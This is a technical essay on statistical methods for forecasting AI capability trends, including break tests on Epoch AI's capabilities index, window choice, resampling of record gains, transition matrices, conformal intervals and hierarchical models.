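Epoch AI had 20 months of data from after the 2024 break when it published. Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their method could detect a future break. They simulated AI models whose ability rises along a straight line and then speeds up, generated benchmark scores for them, estimated ability from those scores alone, and fitted a two-piece line to the frontier. The method flags a break when the ratio of the two slopes passes a threshold.

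The method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

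The example settings are realistic in some ways and easier than real data in others. They include 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread evenly over ten years. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, which gives about 7.5 scores per model, close to the real dataset's 7.4 (own calculation). But real testers don't choose benchmarks at random, and they often publish results late. The noise in ability has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points, whereas real records since April 2024 scatter by about 1.7 points around their trend line (own calculations). The paper's main text and appendix also list somewhat different settings, so "two to three months" is a rough figure.

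False alarms are the larger problem. When the simulated trend never changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that to only about 23%, even if the method caught every real doubling (own calculation). Ho and colleagues recommend using an alarm as a reason to investigate. Their method also misses cases near the threshold, such as the historical ratio of 1.95, which falls just short of the 2 they required.

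### Choosing how far back to look

Many forecasters don't test for a break at all. They pick a start date and fit one line, which makes the same decision less visibly. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three start dates:

| Models included | Doubling time, old task suite | Doubling time, new task suite | Growth in a year, new suite (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for pre-2023 models) | 3.6 times |
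| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

On the new suite, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the other two estimates. METR's bootstrap doesn't account for the choice of start date, which affects the estimate more here than the tasks do.

A short window gives a noisy slope and a long one gives a biased slope. Suppose that m new records arrive each year, evenly spaced, and scatter around the trend with standard deviation σ. For a window of W years, the standard error of the fitted slope is about

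σ × √(12 / (mW³))

Doubling the window therefore makes the slope almost three times as precise, because it adds points and also spreads them further apart.

Now suppose that the true slope rose by d, s years ago. If the window reaches back beyond the break, let v = s/W be the share of the window after it. On average, the fitted slope then falls short of the current one by

d × (1 − 3v² + 2v³)

This is zero when the whole window lies after the break, half of d when the break is in the middle, and nearly all of d when the window is very long.

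Take numbers close to those for the ECI. The slope rose from 8 to 15 points a year exactly one year ago, six records arrive each year, and the scatter is 2 points. The errors in the slope, in points a year, are (own calculations):

| Window | Standard error | Shortfall | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 16 months | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
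| 3 years | 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors. The best window starts slightly before the break, because a few older points reduce the noise more than they add bias. A break can also be too small to act on. By these formulas and with these numbers, a three-year window has a smaller combined error than a one-year window unless the slope has changed by more than about 3.7 points a year.

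The real series behaves the same way. In November 2025 a forecaster could have fitted a line to all 17 of Epoch AI's frontier points or only to the 11 since April 2024. The long fit has a slope of 10.9 (95% interval 9.4 to 12.4) and predicts a score of 162 a year later, with a prediction interval of 152 to 171. The short fit has a slope of 15.9 (13.8 to 18.0) and predicts 170, with an interval of 165 to 176 (own calculations). By November 2026 the best score was 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. The short fit's prediction was closer, but its start date came from a search that used the same scores.

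### What changed in 2024

The forecast after a break in a fitted line depends on what caused the break, which the fit doesn't identify. One possible cause is a new training method, the reinforcement learning used for o1 and later reasoning models. Ho and colleagues point out that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration to reasoning models in a separate comparison of curves. In later Epoch AI data, the best score among models without this training rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year (own calculation), close to the rate before the break.

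The timing fits less well. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and after the end of the break's 90% interval. But a continuous two-piece line can't jump, so it has to bend before a sudden rise in scores to reach the higher ones. The early date is therefore only weak evidence against this explanation.

If reasoning training was the cause, the break should appear first at the developer that adopted it first. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that it did, with progress speeding up in 2024 at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Epoch AI's table supports the claim. OpenAI's best score rose by 2.2 points a year between March 2023 and August 2024, then by 17.1 a year until December 2025. Anthropic's rose by 11.6 a year between July 2023 and October 2024, then by 14.5 a year until November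 2025 (own calculations from the first and last scores). The frontier trend changed mainly because OpenAI sped up and took the lead.

Another possibility is a one-off jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. This shape has one slope and adds a constant to every score after a certain date, so it has as many parameters as the two-piece line. Epoch AI didn't test it. Here it is beside the other two, with the jump at o1 in December 2024, which fits best among the dates tried (own calculations, except the first two BIC values and the 15.5):

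| Shape | BIC, all 17 points | Latest slope | BIC, 13 points from GPT-4 | Latest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 50.4 | 10.9 | 35.4 | 12.7 |
| Two-piece line | 47.0 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| One slope with a jump | 48.0 | 8.8 | 31.6 | 7.7 |

BIC values are comparable only within a column. On the full series, a jump of 7 points fits almost as well as a lasting acceleration, but it implies only slightly more than half as much future growth. On the shorter series, the acceleration clearly fits better. But that series begins right after GPT-4's large jump, so its early stretch may look flat partly because of where it starts.

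The two shapes predict different slopes after the jump, so the slope should show which fits better. The seven records from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro rise by 12.1 points a year, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 16.1 (own calculation). Both predicted slopes fall inside that interval, so a year of records after o1 was not enough to tell the shapes apart. A second year was enough, because the jump shape predicts about 161 for November 2026, far below the 174 that Globaia reports. Explaining the 2026 value with jumps would take at least one more after the 2024 jump.

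The third possibility is that the benchmarks exaggerate the change. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, and benchmark authors favour these tasks for the same reason, so scores could accelerate more than ability in general. The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is weak evidence against this, because both are based on checkable tasks and many of the same models.

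Ho and colleagues tested a narrower version of the idea, that developers optimise for the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the average rate they found. Splitting the benchmarks at random often gave differences as large. This is some evidence against a large distortion, but the test compared only levels of ability, so it can't show whether the distortion has grown.

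The relation between benchmarks may also have changed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies principal component analysis to the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and its share is close to 100% if one general ability explains nearly all of that variation. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from April to September 2024, and 64% for later ones. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 in the first period to 0.43 in the last. Krakauer suggests that a second ability had appeared, separating long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall.

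If that is right, a single index no longer has a fixed meaning. Its slope would depend on how many of its benchmarks reward reasoning, and a change in that mix could look like a change in the pace of progress. But the last period contains only four models, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation, and it would usually account for far more even if the scores were unrelated. Scores on two of the benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, were also close to the maximum by then, which by itself lowers correlations. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor. The result justifies little more than repeating a break test on separate groups of benchmarks.

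### The slope ratio at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a version of this break test to watch for acceleration and reports the results in system cards, the technical documents published with its models. It keeps its own index, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this index has little overlap with Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable. Anthropic fits a two-piece line to its frontier and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

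The ratio depends heavily on where the break is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, quotes two of Anthropic's estimates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second ratio mostly reflects one large jump. If each score scatters by 1.7 points, the slope between two models two months apart has a standard error of about 14 points a year (own calculation).

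Whether a trend appears to have changed can also depend on the choice of benchmarks. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. Its author's best guess at the reason is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

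METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, covers the longest span of these data so far. It is the source of the estimate, mentioned earlier, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Globaia gives the two slopes as about 15 and 29 points a year, almost the same as those Anthropic found in April when it placed the break at Opus 4.5. Adding seven more months and several unreleased models thus changed the slopes little, which is more reassuring than the first estimate was by itself.

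Overall, METR judges that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, a wider range than its fitted interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia also reports METR's guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

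METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. This uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic has set itself warning thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early threshold, though it agrees that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

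When METR added models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Globaia. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, so part of its speed-up was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the true ratio for the field. Or other developers may have tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, which would make their old scores too high and 1.4 too low.

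nostalgebraist prefers something like the catching-up explanation. On this view Anthropic went through the same doubling as OpenAI, a year or more later, and for the same reason: reinforcement learning on a large scale. The frontier has then not doubled in speed twice, and coding assistants need not explain the second break. METR's finding that training compute did not speed up doesn't refute this, since a developer can change how it uses compute without buying more. But the argument rests on the timing and size of two bends in sparse data, which is also thin support for a shared cause.

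Forecasters who accept the doubling still disagree about what happens next. Globaia reports two projections for 2027. If the speed-up was a single step and the new pace holds, progress in 2027 would equal about two years at the old rate. If AI assistance keeps speeding up AI development, it would equal four to five years, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A two-piece line can represent only the first case, because its second slope never changes.

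### Acting on a suspected break

The forecaster can discard the old data, give it less weight, or include the possible change in the statistical model.

Discarding the data from before a break is reasonable when the break is large, its date is fairly clear, and at least a year of records has accumulated since. The ECI met those conditions by late 2025. The acceleration at Anthropic met them less well in April 2026, when there were five months of records since the break. If the apparent break was only one or two models doing well by chance, a forecast fitted to the short window will mistake that chance result for a new trend, and its interval will not reveal the error.

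Down-weighting older points avoids a sharp cut-off. A common choice halves a point's weight for every year of age. On Epoch AI's 17 points this gives a slope of 12.3, much closer to the 10.9 of the full series than to the 15.9 of the recent one (own calculation). Old points still matter because a point's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average date. The four oldest models have less than 4% of the total weight but supply almost half of the spread in dates that determines the slope. Old data can therefore dominate the slope even with a half-life that seems short, so a forecaster should compare the slopes fitted with several half-lives before trusting any of them.

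Modelling the change keeps all the data and includes uncertainty about the break in the forecast. The forecaster can use a Bayesian model that treats the break date as unknown or lets the growth rate drift over time. A simpler method is to fit several trend shapes and weight each by e^(−BIC/2). With equal prior odds, the BIC values for all 17 points give 56% to the two-piece line, 34% to the jump and 10% to the single line (own calculation). The weighted average slope of 12.8 points a year is not the best estimate under any of the three shapes, so it is better to draw each simulated forecast from one shape, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and report the resulting spread. For the ECI in late 2025, that spread would have covered both a return to about 9 points a year and continued growth at about 15.

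## Forecasting from observed jumps between generations

A forecaster who can't tell which trend shape is right can instead use only the amount by which each new record beat the previous one. One method, called resampling, treats each future gain as a random draw from the past gains. The other divides the scale into levels, counts how often the record moved from one level to another, and turns those counts into a table of probabilities called a transition matrix.

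### Resampling past gains

Let S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ be the successive record scores, and let gᵢ = Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁ be the gains between them. The resampling estimate of the chance that the next gain is at most x is

F(x) = (number of past gains that are at most x) / n

Each past gain therefore has a probability of 1/n, and every other value has a probability of zero. To forecast k generations ahead, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

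1. Draw k gains at random from the list, allowing repeats.
2. Add them to the latest record score.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take percentiles of the results.

To forecast capability at a calendar date, the forecaster draws each gain together with the wait that preceded it, and stops when the waits add up to more than the time until that date.

In a 2026 analysis of how long GPT-4 led its index, Epoch AI published scores that provide a worked example. The record passes through 23 models (gains are own calculations, and o3-pro's score comes from a later edition of the index):

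| Release date | Record-setting models | ECI | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | – |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 1.0 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 0.7 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | 135.9, 136.6 | 5.9, 0.7 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.2 |
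| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 2.2 |
| 16 April 2025 | o4-mini, o3 | 146.5, 147.1 | 1.6, 0.6 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 3.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.8, 154.7 | 0.3, 1.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.6, 155.9 | 0.8, 0.3 |
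| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.2, 157.9 | 0.4, 1.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.6, 161.3 | 0.7, 2.7 |

The 22 gains have a median of 1.0 point and a mean of 1.6. The mean is higher because two jumps, to o1-preview and to o1, account for a third of the total rise. Resampling these gains for the five generations after GPT-5.5 Pro gives an average rise of 8.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, while multiplying the median by five gives only 5 points. About 38% of the simulations include at least one jump as large as one of those two (own calculations).

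The standard deviation of 3.6 is somewhat too small, because it was calculated as if the 22 gains were the complete distribution. A forecaster can account for having so few gains by first drawing a new list of 22 from them, with repeats allowed, and then drawing the future gains from that new list. This raises the standard deviation to 3.9 for five generations, and by more than a third for twenty generations (own calculations).

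Errors in the scores have the opposite effect. If one model's score is too high by chance, the gain up to that model is too large and the gain after it is too small. Over several real generations, these errors cancel except for those in the first and last scores. Drawing gains independently loses this cancellation and counts the error again at every step. Drawing short runs of consecutive gains preserves some of it, but a list of 22 gains contains few separate runs.

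### What counts as a gain

The median of 1.0 depends on how record-setters are counted. Six dates in the table have two record-setters, each listed with its own gain, in order of score. Keeping only the best model of each date leaves 16 gains with a median of 1.7. (Epoch AI counts 17 leaders after GPT-4.) Keeping only models that beat the last counted record by at least one point leaves 13 gains with a median of 2.1 (own calculations). All three lists cover the same 35.5-point rise, so a forecast of "the next generation" means little unless the forecaster also states the counting rule.

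Requiring a minimum gain is reasonable because half of the 22 gains are below one point, while the published interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3. Epoch AI applies no such threshold, though it notes that some changes at the top are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

Past gains also change when Epoch AI refits the index. In the edition of 1 September 2026, Claude 3 Opus beats GPT-4 by 0.3 points instead of 1.0. Claude Opus 4.6 no longer sets a record, but Claude Fable 5, which previously scored just below GPT-5.5 Pro, now does. Anyone who resamples gains should therefore do so on many draws of the whole index.

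Longer waits tended to precede larger gains, with a correlation of 0.56 across 15 release dates, leaving out the one that ended GPT-4's year at the top. The forecaster should therefore draw each gain together with its own wait. Over a long horizon, the simulated pace approaches the total gain divided by the total time, which is 11.4 points a year for all 16 pairs and 16.0 without the first pair, GPT-4's 352 days and the one-point gain that ended them (own calculations). Removing that single observation changes the forecast about as much as switching between a long and a short trend line, so a forecaster who resamples must still decide how far back to look.

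### The limit set by a short list

Suppose that the gains are exchangeable, so that every ordering of the n past gains and the next one is equally likely. If there are no ties, the next gain is the largest of all n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), and the smallest with the same probability. Otherwise it lies inside the range of the past gains, which has probability

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

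For the next k gains all to lie inside that range, the largest and the smallest of all n + k gains must both be among the past n. The probability of this is

n(n − 1) / ((n + k)(n + k − 1))

| Past gains | Next gain inside their range | Next gain larger than all of them | Next five gains all inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| 9 | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| 16 | 88% | 6% | 57% |
| 22 | 91% | 4% | 66% |
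| 39 | 95% | 2.5% | 78% |

These figures hold for any distribution of gains, however skewed. Resampling can produce only gains that are already on the list, so its widest possible interval for the next gain has the coverage shown in the second column. With four gains, no interval from this method can reach 80% coverage, and 95% coverage requires at least 39 gains.

After Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the list had four gains, from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The next was o1-preview's 5.9, almost five times the largest so far. A new maximum was not surprising, since the fifth of five exchangeable gains is the largest a fifth of the time, but a forecaster could not have inferred its size from the first four. Over the next five record-setters the index rose 16.5 points, while five draws from the four earlier gains can add at most 6.1. Fitting a normal distribution to those four gains would not have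 helped much, because its 95% interval for the next gain runs from 0.2 to 1.9 (own calculations). The example also gives the forecaster an advantage, because it uses scores from 2026 that nobody had in 2024.

The 22 gains range from 0.3 to 6.2 points. If the next gain is exchangeable with them, it has a 91% chance of falling in that range. Dropping the two smallest and two largest gains narrows the range to 0.4 to 3.0 points and lowers the chance to 74% (own calculations). The upper limit falls by half because only o1-preview and o1 lie above 3.0. The forecast depends more on the probability of another such jump than on anything else on the list, and the evidence for that probability is two models that one company released within about three months.

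### Counting moves between levels

A transition matrix allows the next move to depend on the current level. If Nᵢⱼ is the number of times that the record moved from level i to level j, and Nᵢ is the number of all moves from level i, the estimate is

Pᵢⱼ = Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ

A model that breaks the record but stays at level i counts as a move from i to i. To forecast k generations ahead, the forecaster raises the transition matrix to the power k and reads the row for the current level, which gives the probability of each level after k moves.

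Dividing the ECI into levels five points wide, starting at 125, puts the 23 record-setters into eight levels. A matrix of transitions between these levels has 64 cells, but only 36 are possible because records never fall. The 22 moves from one record-setter to the next fill only 13 of those cells, and every move either stays at the same level or goes up by one (own calculations). The matrix estimated from these moves therefore gives a step of two levels a probability of zero.

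More data doesn't fill the empty cells here as it does in many applications, where the process keeps returning to the same states and every row collects counts over time. A record only rises, so it never returns to a level it has left. Every transition counted from the current level is therefore a stay, because a move out would have made another level the current one. The estimated chance of leaving the current level is always zero, or undefined if the record has only just arrived. This is the method's most serious fault, because it means that a matrix estimated by counting a single frontier series can't forecast progress beyond the level the series has already reached.

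The choice of boundaries determines which of the two failures occurs. With boundaries at 155, 160 and 165, GPT-5.5 Pro is alone in its level, and its row of the matrix has no moves. Shifting every boundary down by 2.5 points puts it in a level with GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, and the matrix then gives a 100% chance that the record stays between 157.5 and 162.5 forever. The same shift makes the move from o1-mini to o1 a two-level step (own calculations). Measurement error adds to the problem because the published interval for GPT-5.5 Pro overlaps four of the original levels.

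The method also relies on the first-order Markov assumption. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) explains this as assuming that the current state captures everything in the past that bears on the future, and applies it to the sequence of tasks within one session with a language model. For AI records, it would mean that a developer with a score of 136 has the same prospects whether it got there by years of gradual scaling or by its first use of a new training method. Its prospects probably differ a great deal between those two cases. The paper's statistical model infers a hidden state that affects success, and a forecaster could likewise add a hidden "new method" state to a model of AI progress. However, the record would have to contain several such episodes for the forecaster to estimate how often that state begins and ends.

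One way to get more counts is to follow test questions instead of whole models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, ran eight models from the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. They kept the questions that every model below some size failed and every larger one answered correctly. Their steps are between sizes within one family, not between generations over time, but a forecaster could count the same moves between generations. Let a be the share of previously failed questions that the next generation solves, and b the share of previously solved questions that it fails. If the current model solves a share s, the next should solve

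s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Thousands of questions would give precise values of a and b for one step, but little information about how a and b vary from one generation to the next. If a and b stay constant, the share of questions solved approaches a/(a + b), which can't exceed 100%, so these counts also can't forecast ability beyond the test. Hu and colleagues discard questions that models alternate between solving and failing as size increases, because they take this as a sign of contaminated training data. That suits their purpose of ranking models, but in a forecast it would set b to zero and make progress look irreversible.

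### Filling the empty cells

A Dirichlet prior is the usual remedy for empty cells. It is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues place one on each row of their matrix. The forecaster gives each cell a positive number αⱼ, which works like a count of imaginary moves made before the data came in. The estimate, which is the average of the posterior, becomes

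Pᵢⱼ = (Nᵢⱼ + αⱼ) / (Nᵢ + α₁ + … + αₘ)

where m is the number of cells in the row. No allowed cell is now zero, and the influence of the prior fades as real moves accumulate. The estimate has also become Bayesian, so a forecaster who fills the cells this way no longer relies on the observed moves alone.

For the current level, where the moves out are always missing, the prior decides nearly everything. Suppose the forecaster allows three moves (a stay, one level up, or two or more levels up) and gives them equal values of α. The chance that the next record-setter reaches a higher level is then as follows (own calculations):

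| Boundaries around the current level | Moves observed | No prior | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 and 165 | none | undefined | 67% | 67% |
| 157.5 and 162.5 | two stays | 0% | 40% | 9% |

All four answers from the prior are consistent with the data. The discussion of priors covers how to justify choosing among them. The prior also can't supply a level that the forecaster forgot to list.

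It is more reliable to count how many levels each move gained, regardless of its starting level. The eight-level example has 15 stays and 7 steps of one level, so the level rose 32% of the time. But this is the resampling method with gains rounded to whole levels. A transition matrix is useful only if moves depend on the starting level, and a single series can't show whether they do because it passes through each level only once.

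DeYoreo and Kottas (2016), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Markovian Model for Nonstationary Time Series*, avoid cutting the scale into levels. They estimate the probability density of the next value given the current value x as a weighted mix of normal distributions:

density of next value = Σ qₗ(x) × Normal(mean aₗ + bₗx, variance sₗ²)

Each component has its own linear relation between the current value and the next, and the weights qₗ(x) are larger for components whose earlier values lay near x. The density can therefore be skewed or have several peaks, and its shape can vary with x. The series need not be stationary, but the rule that links one value to the next must stay the same over time, and a change in training methods would violate this condition. In the main version of the model, the next value also depends only on the latest one.

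Their default prior also fits a frontier series badly. It assumes that, on average, the current value does not help predict the next, and it centres the components on the middle of the data. That is reasonable for their example, the intervals between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which stay within one range. For the ECI record, it would centre new components near 144, about 18 points below the latest record (own calculation). Modelling the logarithms of the gains would work better, because the forecast record could then only rise.

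### Gains that are not exchangeable

The ECI gains probably aren't exchangeable, because they became larger and more frequent at the 2024 break. With one model counted per release date, the first four gains averaged 1.0 points and took 116 days each, while the next twelve averaged 2.6 points and took 56 days each (own calculations).

The forecaster can give recent gains more weight, as with points on a trend line, and so draw them more often, for example by halving the weight for every five gains further back. The drawback is that this reduces the effective number of gains, which is already small.

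This limitation is explicit in conformal prediction, a family of methods for building intervals with guaranteed coverage. In its simplest form, the forecaster ranks the n past gains from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as an upper limit for the next gain. If the gains are exchangeable, the next gain stays at or below this limit with probability at least 1 − α, for the same reason as in the range result. If that position is greater than n, the limit is infinite.

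The same method works for the errors of any forecasting rule. The forecaster ranks past errors by size, then adds the chosen size to the new forecast and subtracts it to get the two ends of the interval. A 95% interval then needs 19 past errors instead of 39, because the method ignores their direction. But those errors must come from gains that the forecaster did not use to fit the rule, and setting aside 19 of the 22 gains leaves only three for fitting.

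For gains that are not exchangeable there is a weighted version. The forecaster fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each past gain, without looking at its size. The unknown next gain gets a weight of 1, and the method treats it as infinitely large, to be cautious. The upper limit is the smallest past gain at which the accumulated weight reaches a share 1 − α of the total. The guarantee becomes

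coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ vᵢdᵢ

Here vᵢ is the weight wᵢ divided by the total weight. The number dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole series would change if gain i and the next gain swapped places. It ranges from 0, when the swap makes no difference, to 1.

The 80% upper limit calculated from the 22 gains is 2.7 points, both with equal weights and with weights that halve every five gains. If the first four gains are useless for predicting the next one (dᵢ = 1) and the others are perfectly comparable (dᵢ = 0), guaranteed coverage is 63% with equal weights and 77% with the halving weights. However, the halving weights give the unknown next gain 13.5% of the total weight, so upper limits at levels above 86.5% are infinite. Equal weights allow finite limits up to the 95.7% level (own calculations). Nobody knows the true dᵢ, and 22 gains are too few to estimate them, so the formula is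 more useful for comparing weighting schemes than for certifying an interval.

An adaptive version does without any assumption about the gains. After each miss the forecaster widens the next interval, and after each success narrows it slightly. If α is the target miss rate and γ the size of the adjustment, the observed miss rate over T forecasts differs from the target by at most

(1 − α + γ) / (γT)

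as long as the forecaster starts at the target and α is below one half. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound after 22 forecasts is 0.86, which excludes almost nothing. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take 380 record-setters, or more than fifty years at the average rate since GPT-4 (own calculations). The guarantee was made for long streams of forecasts, such as daily ones. It also concerns the average over all forecasts, so it would permit the misses to fall exactly on the large jumps.

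Instead of sampling gains, a forecaster can sample the scatter around a trend. Epoch AI does this for the next record-setter after o1-mini and its successors. It refits a straight line to each of 500 resampled versions of the index, puts a Student-t distribution around each line, and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the combined distribution. For 1 January 2027, the 90% interval is 166.2 to 176.4. Unlike resampling, the t distribution can produce scores further from the line than any seen so far, but its tails depend on an assumed shape for the scatter.

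The two approaches also treat a large jump differently. When a forecaster resamples gains, a jump of six points raises all later forecasts by six points. A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend line treats a jump that puts the record above the line as partly temporary and expects smaller gains to follow. The choice matters a great deal for o1, because it determines whether the forecaster treats the jump as a permanent addition or as progress that came early.

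### Jumps in other technologies

Because there have been so few AI generations, we can look at whether other technologies advance in jumps and whether anyone can predict them. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each numerical attribute, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the threshold for the top 1% of components released each year and tracked the highest threshold reached so far. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance.

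Across 29 hand-selected attributes, 49 of 63 runs of substantial advances (78%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total gain. The result changed little with the size threshold. But each window starts with a gain chosen for being large, so the gains in the following years would look small by comparison even if yearly gains were independent draws. The figures do support the claim that large advances seldom occur in consecutive years, so a forecaster who sees one large jump should not simply assume that progress will continue at the same speed.

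The study also tested whether the order of advances carries information. For 204 attributes, it compared the intervals between advances with those obtained by randomly shuffling the dates. One of its two measures differed clearly from chance when dates were shuffled over the whole period, but neither passed the study's threshold for multiple tests when dates were shuffled only within eight-year blocks. This would fit advances whose rate drifts slowly but whose order is otherwise close to random. If AI gains behave similarly, weighting recent gains more heavily makes more sense than searching for a cycle.

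M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict whether an attribute would advance in a given year, using only data from earlier years. Their simpler statistical model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as its recent change and the time since the last advance. The larger model added twenty facts about products and manufacturers, and it did worse in 15 of 19 test years. Its chance of ranking a year with an advance above a year without one was about four percentage points lower on average. It was also badly overconfident. When it gave an advance a 30% to 40% chance, one occurred 10% of the time.

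Even the simpler model did poorly. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.0980, where lower is better. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, and giving every case that same 11% probability would have scored 0.0975 (own calculation). That frequency was known only afterwards, but the comparison suggests that the history of these frontiers gave little help in predicting when the next advance would come, beyond its average rate. The evidence comes from electronic components rather than AI models, and yearly catalogue data are coarser than dated releases. Still, the study had more than two hundred frontiers to learn from, while a forecaster of the ECI has only one.

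## Fitting a Bayesian hierarchical model

The frontier series is short, but each point summarises many test results, and several developers contribute to it. A Bayesian hierarchical model uses all these data at once. It has one equation for each level, from single attempts up to developers. The unknowns at one level share a distribution whose parameters belong to the level above.

The extra structure doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared several families of probabilistic forecasting methods under a common protocol and found that none was best in every case.

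### From single attempts to developers

The lowest level describes attempts. Let y_ijk be 1 if AI model i completes task j on attempt k, and 0 if it fails. Then

y_ijk = 1 with probability p_ij, where p_ij = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the AI model's latent ability, b_j is the task's difficulty, and a_j is the task's discrimination, which sets how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. METR's published method instead gives each AI model its own slope and treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

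The equation treats repeated attempts as independent once ability and difficulty are known. In practice, an AI model may be unusually weak at a particular task for its ability, so its attempts agree more often than they would if independent. A beta-binomial distribution allows for this by letting each AI model's success rate on each task vary around p_ij. METR tried one in its March 2026 note and set the variance of that rate to 0.1 × p(1 − p), which implies a correlation of 0.1 between attempts (own calculation).

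The next level describes tasks:

b_j = α + κ log t_j + u_j, with u_j ~ Normal(0, τ²)

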